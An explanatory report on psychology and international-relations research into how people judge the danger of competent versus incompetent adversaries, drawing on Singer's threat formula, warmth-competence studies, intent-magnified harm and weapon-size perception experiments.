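# Does intelligence inspire fear? How people judge the danger of capable and incompetent adversaries

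## How capability, intention and error enter a judgement of danger

Perceived threat is the judgement that someone or something may do harm. People make such judgements about strangers, rival groups, foreign states, companies that run hazardous facilities and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They nearly always consider how able the other party is, but ability does not always affect the judgement in the same way. A patient hopes that the surgeon is skilled, but a householder is not reassured to learn that a burglar working the street is good at it.

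Skill makes a surgeon more helpful and a burglar more harmful because the surgeon means well and the burglar does not, but intention explains only part of how people judge danger. People often do not know what the other party intends, and they may guess at it partly from how clever the other party seems. A well-meaning surgeon can also kill a patient by mistake, and that risk is much of the reason patients care about skill.

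### Competence, power, threat and fear

Competence is the ability to achieve what one sets out to do, and intelligence is one of several sources of it. In *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin used "intelligent" as one of six words for competence, along with others such as "capable", "effective" and "skillful". Findings about competent people don't necessarily apply to intelligent people, since a locksmith of ordinary intelligence may be better at opening a locked door than a gifted mathematician.

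Power consists of resources such as money, soldiers or weapons, which a person or a state can hold without much skill in using them. The political scientist Stephen Walt separated power from threat in 1985. According to a summary of his theory by the National Defense College of the United Arab Emirates (NDC, 2021), states judge one another by aggregate strength (size, population and economic capabilities), distance, offensive capabilities and offensive intentions. A large, rich state on the far side of an ocean, with few means of attack and no wish to attack, would be very powerful but hardly threatening.

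Ordinary words for strength blur the distinction between capability and intention. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt compared competence with an older measure, "potency", derived from where people place a word between opposites such as strong and weak. In a correlational study and two experiments, they found that potency rises with competence but falls with warmth (roughly, how friendly and well-meaning someone seems), so that the weak end of the scale is warm and incompetent and the strong end is cold and competent. Calling a stranger "strong" may therefore also suggest that the stranger is cold, while calling them "capable" need not.

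Landau-Wells (2024), in *Building from the Brain*, counted 1,141 social-science publications that used the phrase "threat perception" between 1976 and 2023, and objected that it often referred to different things: a rival's tanks, a spoken ultimatum, or the general uncertainty of world politics. She proposes distinguishing between apprehending a danger, whatever its source, and detecting a statement that somebody intends harm under some condition. The danger can be a deadly virus or a fire-breathing dragon, because it need exist only in the mind of the person who apprehends it. An ultimatum needs a speaker, or at least a listener who believes there is one. In this report, perceived threat means the apprehension of danger, as defined at the start.

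Fear may accompany a judgement of danger, but either can occur without the other. An intelligence analyst can rate a foreign navy as a serious threat without feeling afraid, while a nervous flyer can know the accident figures and still be frightened. Oren (2025), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, argues that scholars have neglected what leaders go through while a danger lasts. He opens with the Japanese prime minister Kan Naoto, who slept in his office for a week after the earthquake of March 2011. Even an accurate record of Kan's risk estimates would leave out much of what he experienced that week.

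This limits what we can conclude from combining studies. Suppose one experiment finds that people judge a clever criminal more dangerous than a stupid one, another finds that they judge a rich country more threatening than a poor one, and a survey finds that they are uneasy about a clever machine. Together, these results don't show that intelligence inspires fear, because none of the studies isolated intelligence and only the survey measured anything like fear. The first experiment concerned competence and perceived threat, and the second concerned power.

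Statistics can solve only part of this problem. Researchers often report an *effect size*, written d, which is the difference between the means of two groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). If readers of one story rate their fear at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, readers of another rate it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.25, then d is 0.4. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Even a large effect leaves considerable overlap between the groups. If scores are bell-shaped and d is 0.8, a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 71% of the time, compared with 56% when d is 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one, but it doesn't make a rating of strength equivalent to a rating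 of fear.

### Singer's formula

Defence analysts have long worked with the adage that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to an article on disarmament that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958. Singer's version read:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because the formula uses estimates, it describes how threatened an observer feels, which can differ from the actual danger. A government can feel threatened by weapons its rival does not have, or feel safe beside a rival that is about to attack. Capability here covers both the means to do harm and the skill to use them, so it is broader than competence.

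The multiplication sign matters more, because it means the threat vanishes when either factor reaches zero. In a sum, a heavily armed friend would still count as something of a threat. Singer was writing about the Cold War arms race, and the formula gave him a choice between addressing the weapons and addressing the hostility. Greenhough recounts that he chose the weapons, concluding that states should hand them over to the United Nations rather than dismantle them. Greenhough adds that it was instead the intent that went to zero, when the Soviet Union fell. It may not stay there, since an intention can change in a month, while an arsenal takes years to build.

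*War Is in the Error Term* makes a related argument about why states fight. Having the means to fight cannot alone explain why a state goes to war, because war is costly and the state needs a motive. Assuming that every state has the same motive, such as greed or insecurity, does not help either, since states of similar strength behave differently. An explanation that combines capability with motives that vary from state to state may do better.

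Multiplying capability by intent also makes the effect of each depend on the other. If perceived threat is T = C × I, where capability C and intent I each run from 0 to 1, then raising capability by 0.1 raises the threat by 0.1 × I. The threat therefore rises by nearly as much as capability when intent is near 1, as with the burglar, and does not rise at all when intent is 0.

The formula, which multiplies capability by intent, fails in this last case. If the surgeon has no hostile intent, the threat is zero whatever the surgeon's skill, so the patient should be indifferent between a master and a beginner, but no patient is. For any value of I between 0 and 1, greater capability either raises the threat or leaves it unchanged, so the formula cannot describe ability that reassures. Allowing negative values of I would make capability combined with goodwill count as a benefit, which captures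 the surgeon's power to heal. It would still not explain why a bus driver's skill reassures passengers, who only want him not to crash.

Greenhough notes that Singer's formula resembles a standard calculation in risk management, where the rating of a risk is the probability of an event times its impact. An important difference is that nobody has to intend the event in a risk calculation, which can be a flood or a burst pipe.

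### Warmth and competence

Psychologists studying how people perceive one another reached a similar pair of factors. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) argues that when a social animal meets another of its kind, it must determine at once whether the other is friend or foe, and then whether the other can act on its intentions. The paper calls the judgement of intentions *warmth* and the judgement of ability *competence*, and proposes that these are the two universal dimensions on which people judge one another.

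The idea began with the *stereotype content model*, a theory of how people see social groups that Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in 2002 in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. According to the model, people infer a group's competence from its status and its warmth from whether it competes with them, so they see successful groups as competent and rivals as cold. Each combination of competence and warmth goes with its own emotion.

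| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | pity | admiration |
| **Low warmth** | contempt | envy |

The paper emphasises two mixed combinations, likeable but incapable and capable but cold, and predicts that both are common. The adversary in Singer's formula, who is able and ill-disposed, fits the capable but cold combination. The emotion linked to that combination is envy, and fear is not among the four emotions in the model. A survey that finds a group to be "envied" in this sense therefore shows that people see it as having the traits of a dangerous enemy, but not that anyone is afraid of it.

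Competence and warmth correspond only loosely to Singer's capability and the absence of hostile intent. Competence leaves out material resources that count towards capability, such as tanks and money. Warmth mixes *morality*, the perceived goodness of someone's intentions, with sociability, which is why Landy and colleagues treat the two as separate dimensions. A confidence trickster, for example, is dangerous partly because he is sociable.

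Singer took the two estimates as given and multiplied them, but the psychologists' stereotype content model offers an account of where the estimates come from, so one of them could influence the other.

### Halo and compensation

Suppose a stranger at dinner solves in a minute a puzzle that nobody else at the table could solve. Observers may infer from this whether he is likely to be a good person, even though solving the puzzle is not evidence either way. Psychologists have found two tendencies that lead observers to opposite conclusions.

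The *halo effect* is the habit of inferring one good quality from another, which makes a clever stranger seem kinder and more honest than he otherwise would. The *compensation effect* occurs when people compare two individuals or groups and judge the more competent one to be less warm. A clever stranger therefore seems colder when people compare him with a slow one.

In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, an introduction for general readers, applies the halo effect to individuals and the compensation effect to groups. People who judge someone as warm tend to judge that person as competent too, but they tend to see a social group other than their own as either warm or competent, not both. This is a useful first rule, but compensation also occurs in judgements of individuals. In experiments reported in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005), participants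 formed impressions of two people from descriptions that showed one behaving competently and the other incompetently but left the warmth of both unclear. Participants saw the competent person as colder.

So comparison matters at least as much as the distinction between persons and groups. Groups invite comparison because people seldom think about one nation or profession without also thinking of another. Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd (2010), in *Compensation between warmth and competence*, report that compensation is confined to these two dimensions and does not arise in comparative judgements generally. They use it to explain how mixed stereotypes form, persist and spread in conversation. Yzerbyt, in *The Dimensional Compensation Model*, writes that both reality and strategy constrain such judgements between groups. For example, a team that has just lost by five goals can hardly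 claim to be the better side, but it can still claim to be nicer.

The prediction for the clever stranger therefore depends on whether he is judged alone or alongside someone else. Describing a single person to each participant encourages a halo effect, in which cleverness makes him seem nicer, while describing two people side by side encourages compensation, in which the cleverer one seems nastier. An experimenter's choice of design can thus help determine the result. A plain correlation between ratings has a further weakness, because some people rate everybody highly on everything, and this alone will make competence and warmth appear to go together.

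Seeming cold is also different from seeming dangerous. In the research just described, both effects concern warmth, which includes friendliness. People can judge someone more distant than his neighbour without thinking he wants to hurt anyone. Compensation raises perceived threat only if seeing a person as less warm also makes people more likely to think he intends harm.

### Harm by blunder

Singer's product leaves out the harm a patient fears from a poor surgeon. This is *harm by blunder*, which results from error or lack of skill. *Harm by design* is harm that an agent intends, or accepts as a consequence of pursuing its goal. It does not require malice. A factory owner who knows that the waste will poison a river, and discharges it anyway to save money, does harm by design even if he wishes the villagers downstream well. If the waste escapes because a fitter installed the valve backwards,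 the harm is by blunder.

An *adversary* is a person, group or system that the judge believes wants harm or is willing to cause it. An *operator* is a person or organisation that others rely on to run something hazardous safely, such as a surgeon, a bus driver or a power company. People mostly worry about harm by design from adversaries and harm by blunder from operators, but any agent can do both.

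An example with invented numbers, purely illustrative, shows how the two combine. Let q be the chance that an agent makes a hostile attempt, and let any harm that results, by design or by blunder, amount to 100 units of damage. An able agent succeeds in 80% of hostile attempts and commits a harmful blunder 5% of the time. An inept agent succeeds in 20% of attempts and blunders 30% of the time. Assume that blunders are equally likely whether or not the agent is hostile, and that the damage adds up. Then:

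- expected harm from the able agent = 100 × (0.80q + 0.05) = 80q + 5
- expected harm from the inept agent = 100 × (0.20q + 0.30) = 20q + 30

| Chance of a hostile attempt (q) | Able agent | Inept agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 34 |
| 0.42 | about 38 | about 38 |
| 0.70 | 61 | 44 |
| 1 | 85 | 50 |

The two lines cross where 80q + 5 = 20q + 30, which gives q = 25/60, or about 0.42. The inept agent is more dangerous below that point, and the able agent is more dangerous above it. At q = 0, where only blunders cause harm, competence cuts the expected harm from 30 to 5, as in the surgeon's case. The burglar's case is at the other end of the table, where the able agent's higher rate of success adds more harm than the inept agent's extra blunders.

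If a blunder and a successful attack do equal damage, the crossing point is the difference in blunder rates divided by the difference in success rates, here 0.25 / 0.60, or about 0.42. If a blunder does only 20 units of damage and a successful attack does 100, the lines cross at a q of about 0.08, so even a slight suspicion of an attack makes the capable agent more dangerous. If a blunder does 300 units, the lines do not cross between 0 and 1, and the inept agent is more dangerous even when an attack is certain. The judgement therefore depends heavily on what the agent controls. A careless reactor crew may make mistakes as often as a careless clerk, but its mistakes can do far more damage.

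The example also treats competence as a single quality that both improves attacks and prevents accidents, but in practice someone can be good at one and bad at the other. A daring burglar may be clumsy, and a brilliant engineer may skip the checklist. People also tend to give the most hazardous jobs to those who seem most able, so an able operator may rarely make mistakes but do enormous damage when they do.

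Halo and compensation affect judgements of danger by changing q. Suppose someone who knows nothing of two strangers' intentions sets q at 0.3 for both. The expected harm is 36 from the inept stranger and 29 from the able one, who therefore seems slightly safer. If a halo leads the judge to lower the able stranger's q to 0.1, that stranger's expected harm falls to 13. If compensation leads the judge to raise it to 0.6, the expected harm rises to 53, and the able stranger seems much more dangerous than the inept one. Only the judge's estimate of q differs between these cases, so an observer who seems to be reacting to ability may in fact be reacting to an intention inferred from it.

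The calculation is best used as a yardstick for real judgements, since it doesn't describe how people actually make them. Landau-Wells tested the common assumption that people think about the harms of conflict as they think about economic costs. She compared patterns of brain activity across 126 studies and found no support for it. She also links the brain activity involved in reasoning about people who intend harm to distorted perceptions of how large the harm is and to a stronger desire for blame and punishment. People may therefore weigh the same damage differently depending on whether it was done on purpose or by accident. If intended harm counted double, the lines in the example would cross at a q of about 0.21, half the original figure, and able agents would alarm people at a much lower q than expected harm alone would warrant.

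### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best way to find out whether competence itself changes a judgement of danger. If researchers randomly assign participants to read about either a clever thief or a clumsy one, and the two stories are otherwise the same, then the cleverness explains any reliable difference in how dangerous the thief seems. Keeping the stories otherwise the same is difficult because clever thieves in stories tend to get away with the money, so readers may be judging the loss instead of the skill.

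The larger concern is whether a result applies outside the study. Landau-Wells acknowledges this problem in brain-imaging research. A single study usually has between fifteen and fifty participants, who lie in a scanner under conditions very unlike a crisis, and leaders hardly ever take part. However, she cites an analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 paired treatments from experiments on international relations, in which elites and ordinary members of the public responded similarly to the great majority. This eases the concern about who takes part, but participants still lose nothing if they misjudge a fictional enemy.

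Surveys reach many more people and can cover real groups, companies and machines. They can show how common an attitude is and whether it changes over the years, but they are less useful for explaining what causes it. If respondents who consider a group clever also consider it hostile, they may distrust the group because it seems clever, they may see its successes as cunning because they already distrust it, or a history of rivalry may have produced both views. Wording also matters, since people may answer a question about "concern" differently from one about "fear".

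Historical cases have stakes that laboratory experiments lack. Archives also sometimes let historians compare what people feared with what an adversary actually had and planned, a comparison that experiments and surveys usually cannot offer. But capability, intention, ideology and luck all vary together from case to case, so their effects are hard to separate. Historians also write more about misjudgements that ended in disaster than about correct estimates after which nothing happened, so even a long list of cases is a poor guide to how often people misjudge an adversary.

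Published arguments can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but they don't measure people's opinions. The example above, for instance, shows that a purely multiplicative formula cannot account for the surgeon. When an agent has no close precedent, there is no record of past behaviour from which to estimate q, so a judgement of its danger may have to rely heavily on argument. Even a well-reasoned argument makes its conclusion only as likely as its premises, and checking those usually requires some other kind of evidence.

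## Experiments on judging competent and incompetent wrongdoers

According to Landy and colleagues, Peeters reported in 1992 that participants preferred friends who were competent, with traits such as being industrious and practical, and enemies who lacked those traits. But they wanted both friends and enemies to have moral traits such as trustworthiness and tolerance, which makes sense because an enemy who keeps his promises is easier to live with.

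The preference for incompetent enemies fits Singer's formula, in which capability adds to the threat from anyone with hostile intent. But people could have this preference without judging any particular competent enemy more harshly than an incompetent one. Wojciszke, Bazinska and Jaworski (1998) studied impressions of particular people in *On the Dominance of Moral Categories in Impression Formation*. They expected morality to matter more than competence because it bears more directly on whether to approach or avoid someone. In their fourth study, participants read about characters who pursued good or bad aims with high or low competence. Characters with bad aims always made a negative impression, and the competent ones made the worst impression.

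Landy and colleagues found that these stories did not separate ability from outcome. In one, a well-meaning character named Andrew is in a hurry but stops to help a woman whose car won't start. The competent Andrew finds the fault at once and gets the car going with an ingenious trick, while the incompetent Andrew cannot repair it. Readers who think better of the competent Andrew may admire his skill, or may just be glad that the woman can drive home. The stories about wrongdoers had the same problem, since the competent wrongdoer also succeeded. To separate ability from outcome, a researcher has to describe the ability and leave out the result, or write about a skilled villain who fails through bad luck.

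### Ability without the outcome

Landy, Piazza and Goodwin based a series of experiments, published in 2016, on a theory about what each kind of trait reveals. Morality indicates what a person is likely to want. Competence indicates how likely he is to get it on his own, and sociability how likely he is to get it with other people's help, because outgoing people find allies more easily. If this is right, people should always welcome good intentions, but they should welcome competence and sociability mainly in those who mean well.

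The theory allows a weak and a strong prediction. The weak prediction is that competence improves people's impression of an immoral person, but less than it improves their impression of a moral one. The strong prediction is that competence makes people think worse of an immoral person.

Study 2 used the simplest materials. Ninety-nine undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania gave their overall impressions of 128 imaginary people, each described with two adjectives, such as "dishonest" and "skillful". Landy's doctoral dissertation, *Morality, Sociability, and Competence* (2015), where these experiments first appeared, gives the average ratings on a scale from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Moral people scored 2.56 if they were competent and 0.37 if they were not. Immoral people scored −1.34 if competent and −2.71 if not.

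Competence therefore raised the impression of a moral person by 2.19 points and that of an immoral person by 1.37. The difference of 0.82 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one quality depends on the level of the other. This supports the weak prediction but counts against the strong one, because competence still improved the impression of immoral people, with a large effect (d = 1.20). Landy suggests that readers may not have imagined a thoroughly immoral person. An "untrustworthy" person might just tell white lies, and his competence would be useful to others whenever he behaved well.

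In Study 3, the researchers used stories instead of adjectives and recruited 640 people online instead of using students. Each participant read five stories about someone pursuing a goal, and the moral and immoral versions differed as little as possible. In the immoral version of one story, a con artist tries to trick an innocent man out of his money. In the moral version, a spy tries the same trick on a warlord who would use the money to harm civilians. In another story, a hacker breaks into a bank's computers either to steal or to find weaknesses that the bank can repair. Every story ended before the reader learned whether the plan worked.

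When the stories left out the outcome, competence improved impressions of well-meaning characters by 1.95 points (d = 1.63) but of wrongdoers by only 0.16 (d = 0.14). Competent wrongdoers did not make the worst impression, although they had in the 1998 study by Wojciszke and colleagues. This makes it more likely that the 1998 readers were reacting to the success of the wrongdoing rather than the skill behind it, but the two sets of stories also differed in other ways.

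### Preferring a wrongdoer to be inept

In Study 4, Landy and colleagues told 113 undergraduates one thing about an acquaintance, for example that he had a reputation for being dishonest, and asked whether they would prefer him to be intelligent or unintelligent. Participants preferred moral acquaintances to be competent and immoral ones to be incompetent, with average ratings of 2.46 and −1.39 on a scale from −4 (strong preference for incompetence) to +4 (strong preference for competence). Peeters's participants had similarly wanted their enemies to be incompetent.

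The researchers also did the reverse, telling participants how competent the acquaintance was and asking about his morality. Participants preferred moral acquaintances in every case, but more strongly when the acquaintance was competent (2.91) than when he was not (1.54).

Participants disagreed considerably, which the averages don't show. Landy found that 66 of the 113 participants wanted competence in moral acquaintances, incompetence in immoral ones, and morality regardless of competence. Random answering would have produced about seven. The other 47 lacked at least one of these preferences, so the wish for incompetent wrongdoers was common but far from universal.

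Another possible reason for the reversal is that participants felt a dishonest person doesn't deserve the benefits of being clever. If so, their answers had little to do with the harm he might do. To avoid this problem, Landy and colleagues asked 225 people in Study 5 how a trait would change their impression of a man called Mike, rather than which traits they would like him to have.

There were three versions of Mike. The very immoral one was extremely dishonest, had invented sexual harassment charges to get a coworker fired because the coworker didn't respect him enough, and took great pleasure in cheating on his girlfriends. The slightly immoral one had exaggerated a coworker's laziness to get him fired, and had cheated once and regretted it. The moral one had tried to get an effective coworker promoted. Participants expected competence to improve their impression of the moral Mike by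 1.47 points and of the slightly immoral Mike by 0.72, but to worsen their impression of the very immoral Mike by 0.28.

That last figure is the best support in these experiments for the view that ability makes a bad man seem worse, but it is weak. The effect is small (d = 0.21), and if competence made no difference, chance would produce a result this far from zero about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The evidence that sociability counts against a very immoral man was firmer, with a drop of 0.43 points that met this standard.

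The hint of a reversal for competence disappeared in Study 6, which had 250 participants. Landy and colleagues described a man as thoroughly dishonest, or as thoroughly lacking in compassion, and again asked how further traits would change the impression of him. Competence changed it by 0.15 points, which was indistinguishable from no change. Learning that the dishonest man was compassionate, or that the uncompassionate man was honest, improved it by 0.53 points. The researchers included this comparison to check whether any favourable trait would lose its value in a bad person, and they found that moral traits did not.

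The table gives Landy's average ratings for competence from the four experiments that measured impressions.

| What participants rated | Person | If competent | If incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression (Study 2) | Moral | 2.56 | 0.37 |
| | Immoral | −1.34 | −2.71 |
| Overall impression (Study 3) | Moral | 1.94 | −0.01 |
| | Immoral | −2.53 | −2.69 |
| Expected change in impression (Study 5) | Moral | 1.47 | −1.13 |
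| | Slightly immoral | 0.72 | −0.89 |
| | Very immoral | −0.28 | −1.07 |
| Expected change in impression (Study 6) | Moral | 2.05 | −2.07 |
| | Immoral | 0.15 | −1.87 |

In every row, the competent person does better than the incompetent one, even in the row for the very immoral Mike. Participants expected to think less of Mike if they learned he was skilled, and even less if they learned he was unskilled. Landy and colleagues call this paradoxical and leave it for later research. Competence mostly stops improving impressions of an immoral person, but it hardly ever makes them worse. Incompetence came out ahead only when the researchers asked people what they would prefer.

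### A bad impression is not a judgement of danger

None of these questions was about how dangerous the person seemed. An overall impression includes respect, liking and perhaps amusement, as well as any sense of threat. A reader may find a clumsy con man pathetic and a polished one impressive, yet fear only the polished one. Most of the wrongs in the stories also couldn't happen to the reader. Mike's victims, for example, are his coworkers and girlfriends.

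After each story in Study 3, participants also rated how likely the character was to have succeeded, which comes closer to a rating of danger. Averaged over good and bad characters, competence raised the likelihood rating by 2.92 points on a nine-point scale, and sociability raised it by 1.99. So participants used ability to predict whether a plan would work. By Singer's formula, a con artist who is more likely to succeed is a greater threat, but participants' impressions of the wrongdoers barely changed with competence.

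The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of competence's effect on the impression came through the perceived chance of success. This indirect effect was 1.79 points for the well-meaning characters. For the wrongdoers it was smaller, as the theory predicts, but still positive, at 0.77. If the impressions had been judgements of danger, wrongdoers who seemed more likely to succeed should have made a worse impression. The model cannot establish cause and effect here, because the researchers varied competence but only measured the perceived chance of success. Even so, these impressions seem a poor measure of perceived threat.

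The preferences in Study 4 are a better, though still indirect, guide to fear. The harm an able wrongdoer could do is an obvious reason to want him to be inept, but most people would also prefer a less able rival for promotion, without being afraid of him.

Landy's dissertation includes some figures on fear, but they come from ratings of groups, not from an experiment that varied competence. The groups that people feared scored 4.26 for competence, well below those they envied (6.88) or admired (7.57) and close to those they held in contempt (4.17). Feared groups scored even lower for morality, at 2.77. If fear mainly followed competence, the feared groups should have scored closer to the envied ones for competence. Similarly, in a separate analysis in the dissertation, a group's perceived competence strongly predicted envy but did not reliably predict antipathy, which depended mostly on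 low perceived morality.

These figures don't show that competence has no effect on fear. People may fear a group for its size or its readiness to use violence, neither of which requires much skill. The low competence ratings may also result from people's low opinion of the group's morals.

### Underrating the wrongdoer

*Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) tested whether people take immorality as a sign of incompetence (the "inept sinner"), as a sign of the single-minded efficiency of someone unhindered by scruples (the "evil genius"), or as irrelevant to competence. Across six studies with 1,567 participants, the evidence favoured the "inept sinner" view.

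In a pilot survey of 98 people, 80% said that immoral behaviour in private life reveals nothing about how competent a person is at work. Stellar and Willer then divided 490 students into four groups. The groups read about men who had behaved badly outside work (by stealing from a shop, neglecting an elderly parent or cheating on a spouse), men who had behaved well in similar situations (for instance by looking after the parent), men who had failed to learn a skill such as swimming or painting, or men who had learned one quickly. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the immoral men lowest for competence at their jobs, at 4.57, compared with 6.29 for the men who had failed to learn a skill, 6.63 for the quick learners and 7.40 for the well-behaved men.

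The effect also appeared when participants watched the behaviour themselves. In one study, 195 people saw a video of a game in which the first player receives 10 dollars and sends all of it to the second, and the experimenter quadruples the sum. The second player then either splits the 40 dollars or keeps everything. On a ten-point scale of competence, participants rated the player who kept the money 5.23 and the one who split it 8.16 (d = 1.64). If the selfish player's aim was to make money, he had achieved it completely. Participants seem to have counted getting on with others as part of competence, along with the ability to reach one's own goals.

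Stellar and Willer offer a similar explanation. They propose that people see immoral behaviour as a failure of social intelligence, meaning skill in understanding and dealing with others, and then infer a general lack of competence. In support, they found that moral information changed ratings of social qualities more than ratings of less social ones, which an indiscriminate halo effect would not predict. Participants also rated a man's competence at 5.28 when his coworkers had supposedly rated him low in morality, and at 6.27 when they had supposedly rated him high. The coworkers' ratings of his warmth made no reliable difference to how competent he seemed.

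The direct test of the explanation was less convincing. In the last study, for which the researchers registered their predictions in advance, the immoral man scored 0.88 points below the moral man when participants knew nothing about his social intelligence. When they learned that he was highly socially intelligent, the gap was 0.30 points and no longer statistically significant. But the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that signs of social skill restore a wrongdoer's reputation for competence.

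This means that the two estimates in Singer's formula, capability and intent, are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer puts a stranger's capability at 0.7 and his hostile intent at 0.2, which makes the perceived threat 0.14. The observer then learns that the stranger has cheated several people, and raises the intent estimate to 0.8. If the capability estimate stays the same, the perceived threat rises to 0.56. If the same news leads the observer to lower the capability estimate to 0.5, the perceived threat rises only to 0.40. The stranger still seems more dangerous than before, but the observer has underrated him if his capability is really 0.7.

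These experiments don't establish whether people make this mistake with real adversaries. Stellar and Willer did not test whether immoral people are less competent, and if they are, people may be right to lower their estimates. In one of their studies, other people had caught the wrongdoer cheating, which is some evidence of ineptness. All their wrongdoers were of moderate or unknown ability, and the researchers suggest that strong evidence of competence would reduce the effect. It may therefore be weaker for a criminal with a long record of successful robberies than for a stranger known only to be dishonest.

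A low rating for competence does not always mean that someone seems harmless. Stellar and Willer discuss an earlier study by Gray and Wegner in which participants compared a psychopath with a chief executive. They rated the executive higher for agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, but considered the psychopath more capable of doing harm. People may believe that a man would be bad at running a company but good at hurting someone, and a question about general competence would measure only the first belief.

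### The same loss, on purpose or by mistake

People may also judge the same damage to be worse when an adversary intends it than when a bungling operator causes it by accident. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) gave participants accounts of identical harms that were either deliberate or accidental. In one experiment, which had 80 participants according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the chief executive of a profit-sharing company makes a bad investment that costs his employees part of their pay. The Huffington Post reported that some participants learned he had done it on purpose and others that he had made an innocent mistake. Those who believed he had done it on purpose considered the pay cut worse, although the employees lost the same amount.

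People might call a deliberate loss "worse" simply because they condemn the person responsible. Ames and Fiske therefore also asked participants to estimate the damage in money, and in some cases rewarded them for accuracy. Participants still gave higher estimates for intended harms. The researchers attribute this to a motive to blame, which leads people to see more damage. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they acknowledge that psychologists usually infer this motive from other answers, such as ratings of blameworthiness, and they use methods from animal research to measure it more directly.

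The chief executive who errs is an inept operator, as defined earlier, and the one who loses the money on purpose intends the harm. Ames and Fiske's result therefore suggests that people will see more damage in malicious acts than in merely inept ones, even when the damage is equal. If they judge risks the same way, they will start to worry more about an able agent than an inept one while the inept one is still likely to do them more harm, as in the earlier example where intended harm counted double.

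This goes beyond the experiment, in which participants assessed losses that had already happened rather than losses that might happen. People might magnify a deliberate harm less when they are estimating a risk than after the event, when they have someone to blame. The comparison of the two executives also does not show how people weigh a capable malicious agent against a clumsy malicious one, since the magnification comes from the intent and would apply to both.

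Ames and Fiske think the effect influences public spending. Quoted in *Intent to Harm*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science, they argue that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks, when some of that money might do more good against malnutrition or global warming. They accept that political pressure could produce the same pattern of spending, and the experiments did not involve policymakers' budgets.

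Learning that someone means harm may thus distort a judgement of danger in two opposite directions. It can make the person seem less able than he is, as Stellar and Willer found, and make the damage he does seem greater. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of doing 100 units of damage, so the expected harm is 80. An observer who puts the chance at 60% and overestimates the damage by a third also arrives at 80, because the two errors cancel out. If the observer overestimated the damage by less than that, he would underestimate the danger.

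## Experiments on how strong people imagine their enemies to be

*Formidability* is the perceived ability to win a fight. It depends on skill, size, age, strength, weapons and the number of friends on each side. Someone facing a possible attacker has to weigh all of these quickly and then fight, run or give way.

Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook, of the anthropology department at the University of California, Los Angeles, propose that the mind simplifies the task of judging an opponent by summing up his advantages as imagined body size. If they are right, a man with a gun should seem taller and more muscular than he would without it. Fessler, Holbrook and Snyder (2012), in *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)*, give two reasons to expect this. Size and strength help to decide fights in many species, so evolution may have adapted a very old way of judging opponents by size to include newer advantages.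 Children also learn from infancy that the bigger person wins. The researchers favour a combination of the two explanations, but accept that their results fit either one alone.

### Weapons and imagined height

If gun owners were taller than other people, participants who pictured a gunman as tall might just be reporting what they had seen. Fessler and colleagues first checked for this in a survey of 338 American adults and found no significant difference in height between owners and non-owners of the same sex.

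The researchers then told participants in the main experiments that the study was about judging height from hands. Each participant saw photographs of several men's hands, each holding an object supposedly included for scale. The men had nearly identical hands and took turns holding the objects, so any differences in the estimates could not be due to their hands.

In Study 1, 424 people saw a handgun, a power drill, a small saw and a caulking gun (a pistol-shaped tool for squeezing out sealant) and judged the height of the man holding each one. They judged the man with the handgun to be the tallest, 1.42 inches (3.6 cm) taller than the man with the drill (d of about 0.50). The height differences between him and the men with the other two tools were roughly half as large. Participants also chose each man's overall size from six silhouettes, and they picked larger figures for the gunman than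 for the others.

Study 3 used a bigger handgun and a bigger saw, with 628 participants. Participants judged the man with the gun to be taller than the men with the drill and the caulking gun, but not reliably taller than the man with the saw. This result fits the hypothesis poorly, because a separate group of 102 people had rated a handgun as far more harmful than a large saw.

Participants may also have associated guns with the muscular men who carry them in films, or assumed that a man needs strength to control a powerful handgun. For Study 5 the researchers therefore chose a kitchen knife, which takes little strength to use and which 71% of people in a preliminary study associated mainly with women. They compared it with a builder's paintbrush, which 92% associated with men, and a toy water pistol, which 96% associated with boys. If participants were relying on such associations, the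 man with the paintbrush should have seemed the biggest. Instead, the 541 participants judged the man with the knife to be taller, larger and more muscular than the man with the paintbrush or the water pistol.

The table shows the average height estimates alongside other participants' ratings of how harmful each object would be as a weapon, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | Object in the man's hand | Harmfulness | Estimated height (inches) |
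|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Handgun | 8.95 | 69.45 |
| | Drill | 6.07 | 68.03 |
| | Small saw | 5.75 | 68.75 |
| | Caulking gun | 3.10 | 68.63 |
| Study 3 | Larger handgun | not rated | 69.83 |
| | Large saw | 6.75 | 69.64 |
| | Drill | 6.07 | 69.31 |
| | Caulking gun | 3.10 | 67.54 |
| Study 5 | Kitchen knife | 7.65 | 68.64 |
| | Water pistol | 2.42 | 67.68 |
| | Paintbrush | 1.63 | 68.07 |

People always gave the tallest estimate to the man holding the most dangerous object, but the other estimates followed the order of danger less consistently. In Study 1, the man with the drill seemed the shortest of the four, although people considered a drill about twice as harmful as a caulking gun. The knife result is the hardest to explain by anything other than danger, but the effect is small, as the man with the knife seemed only 0.57 inches taller than the man with the paintbrush (d of about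 0.20).

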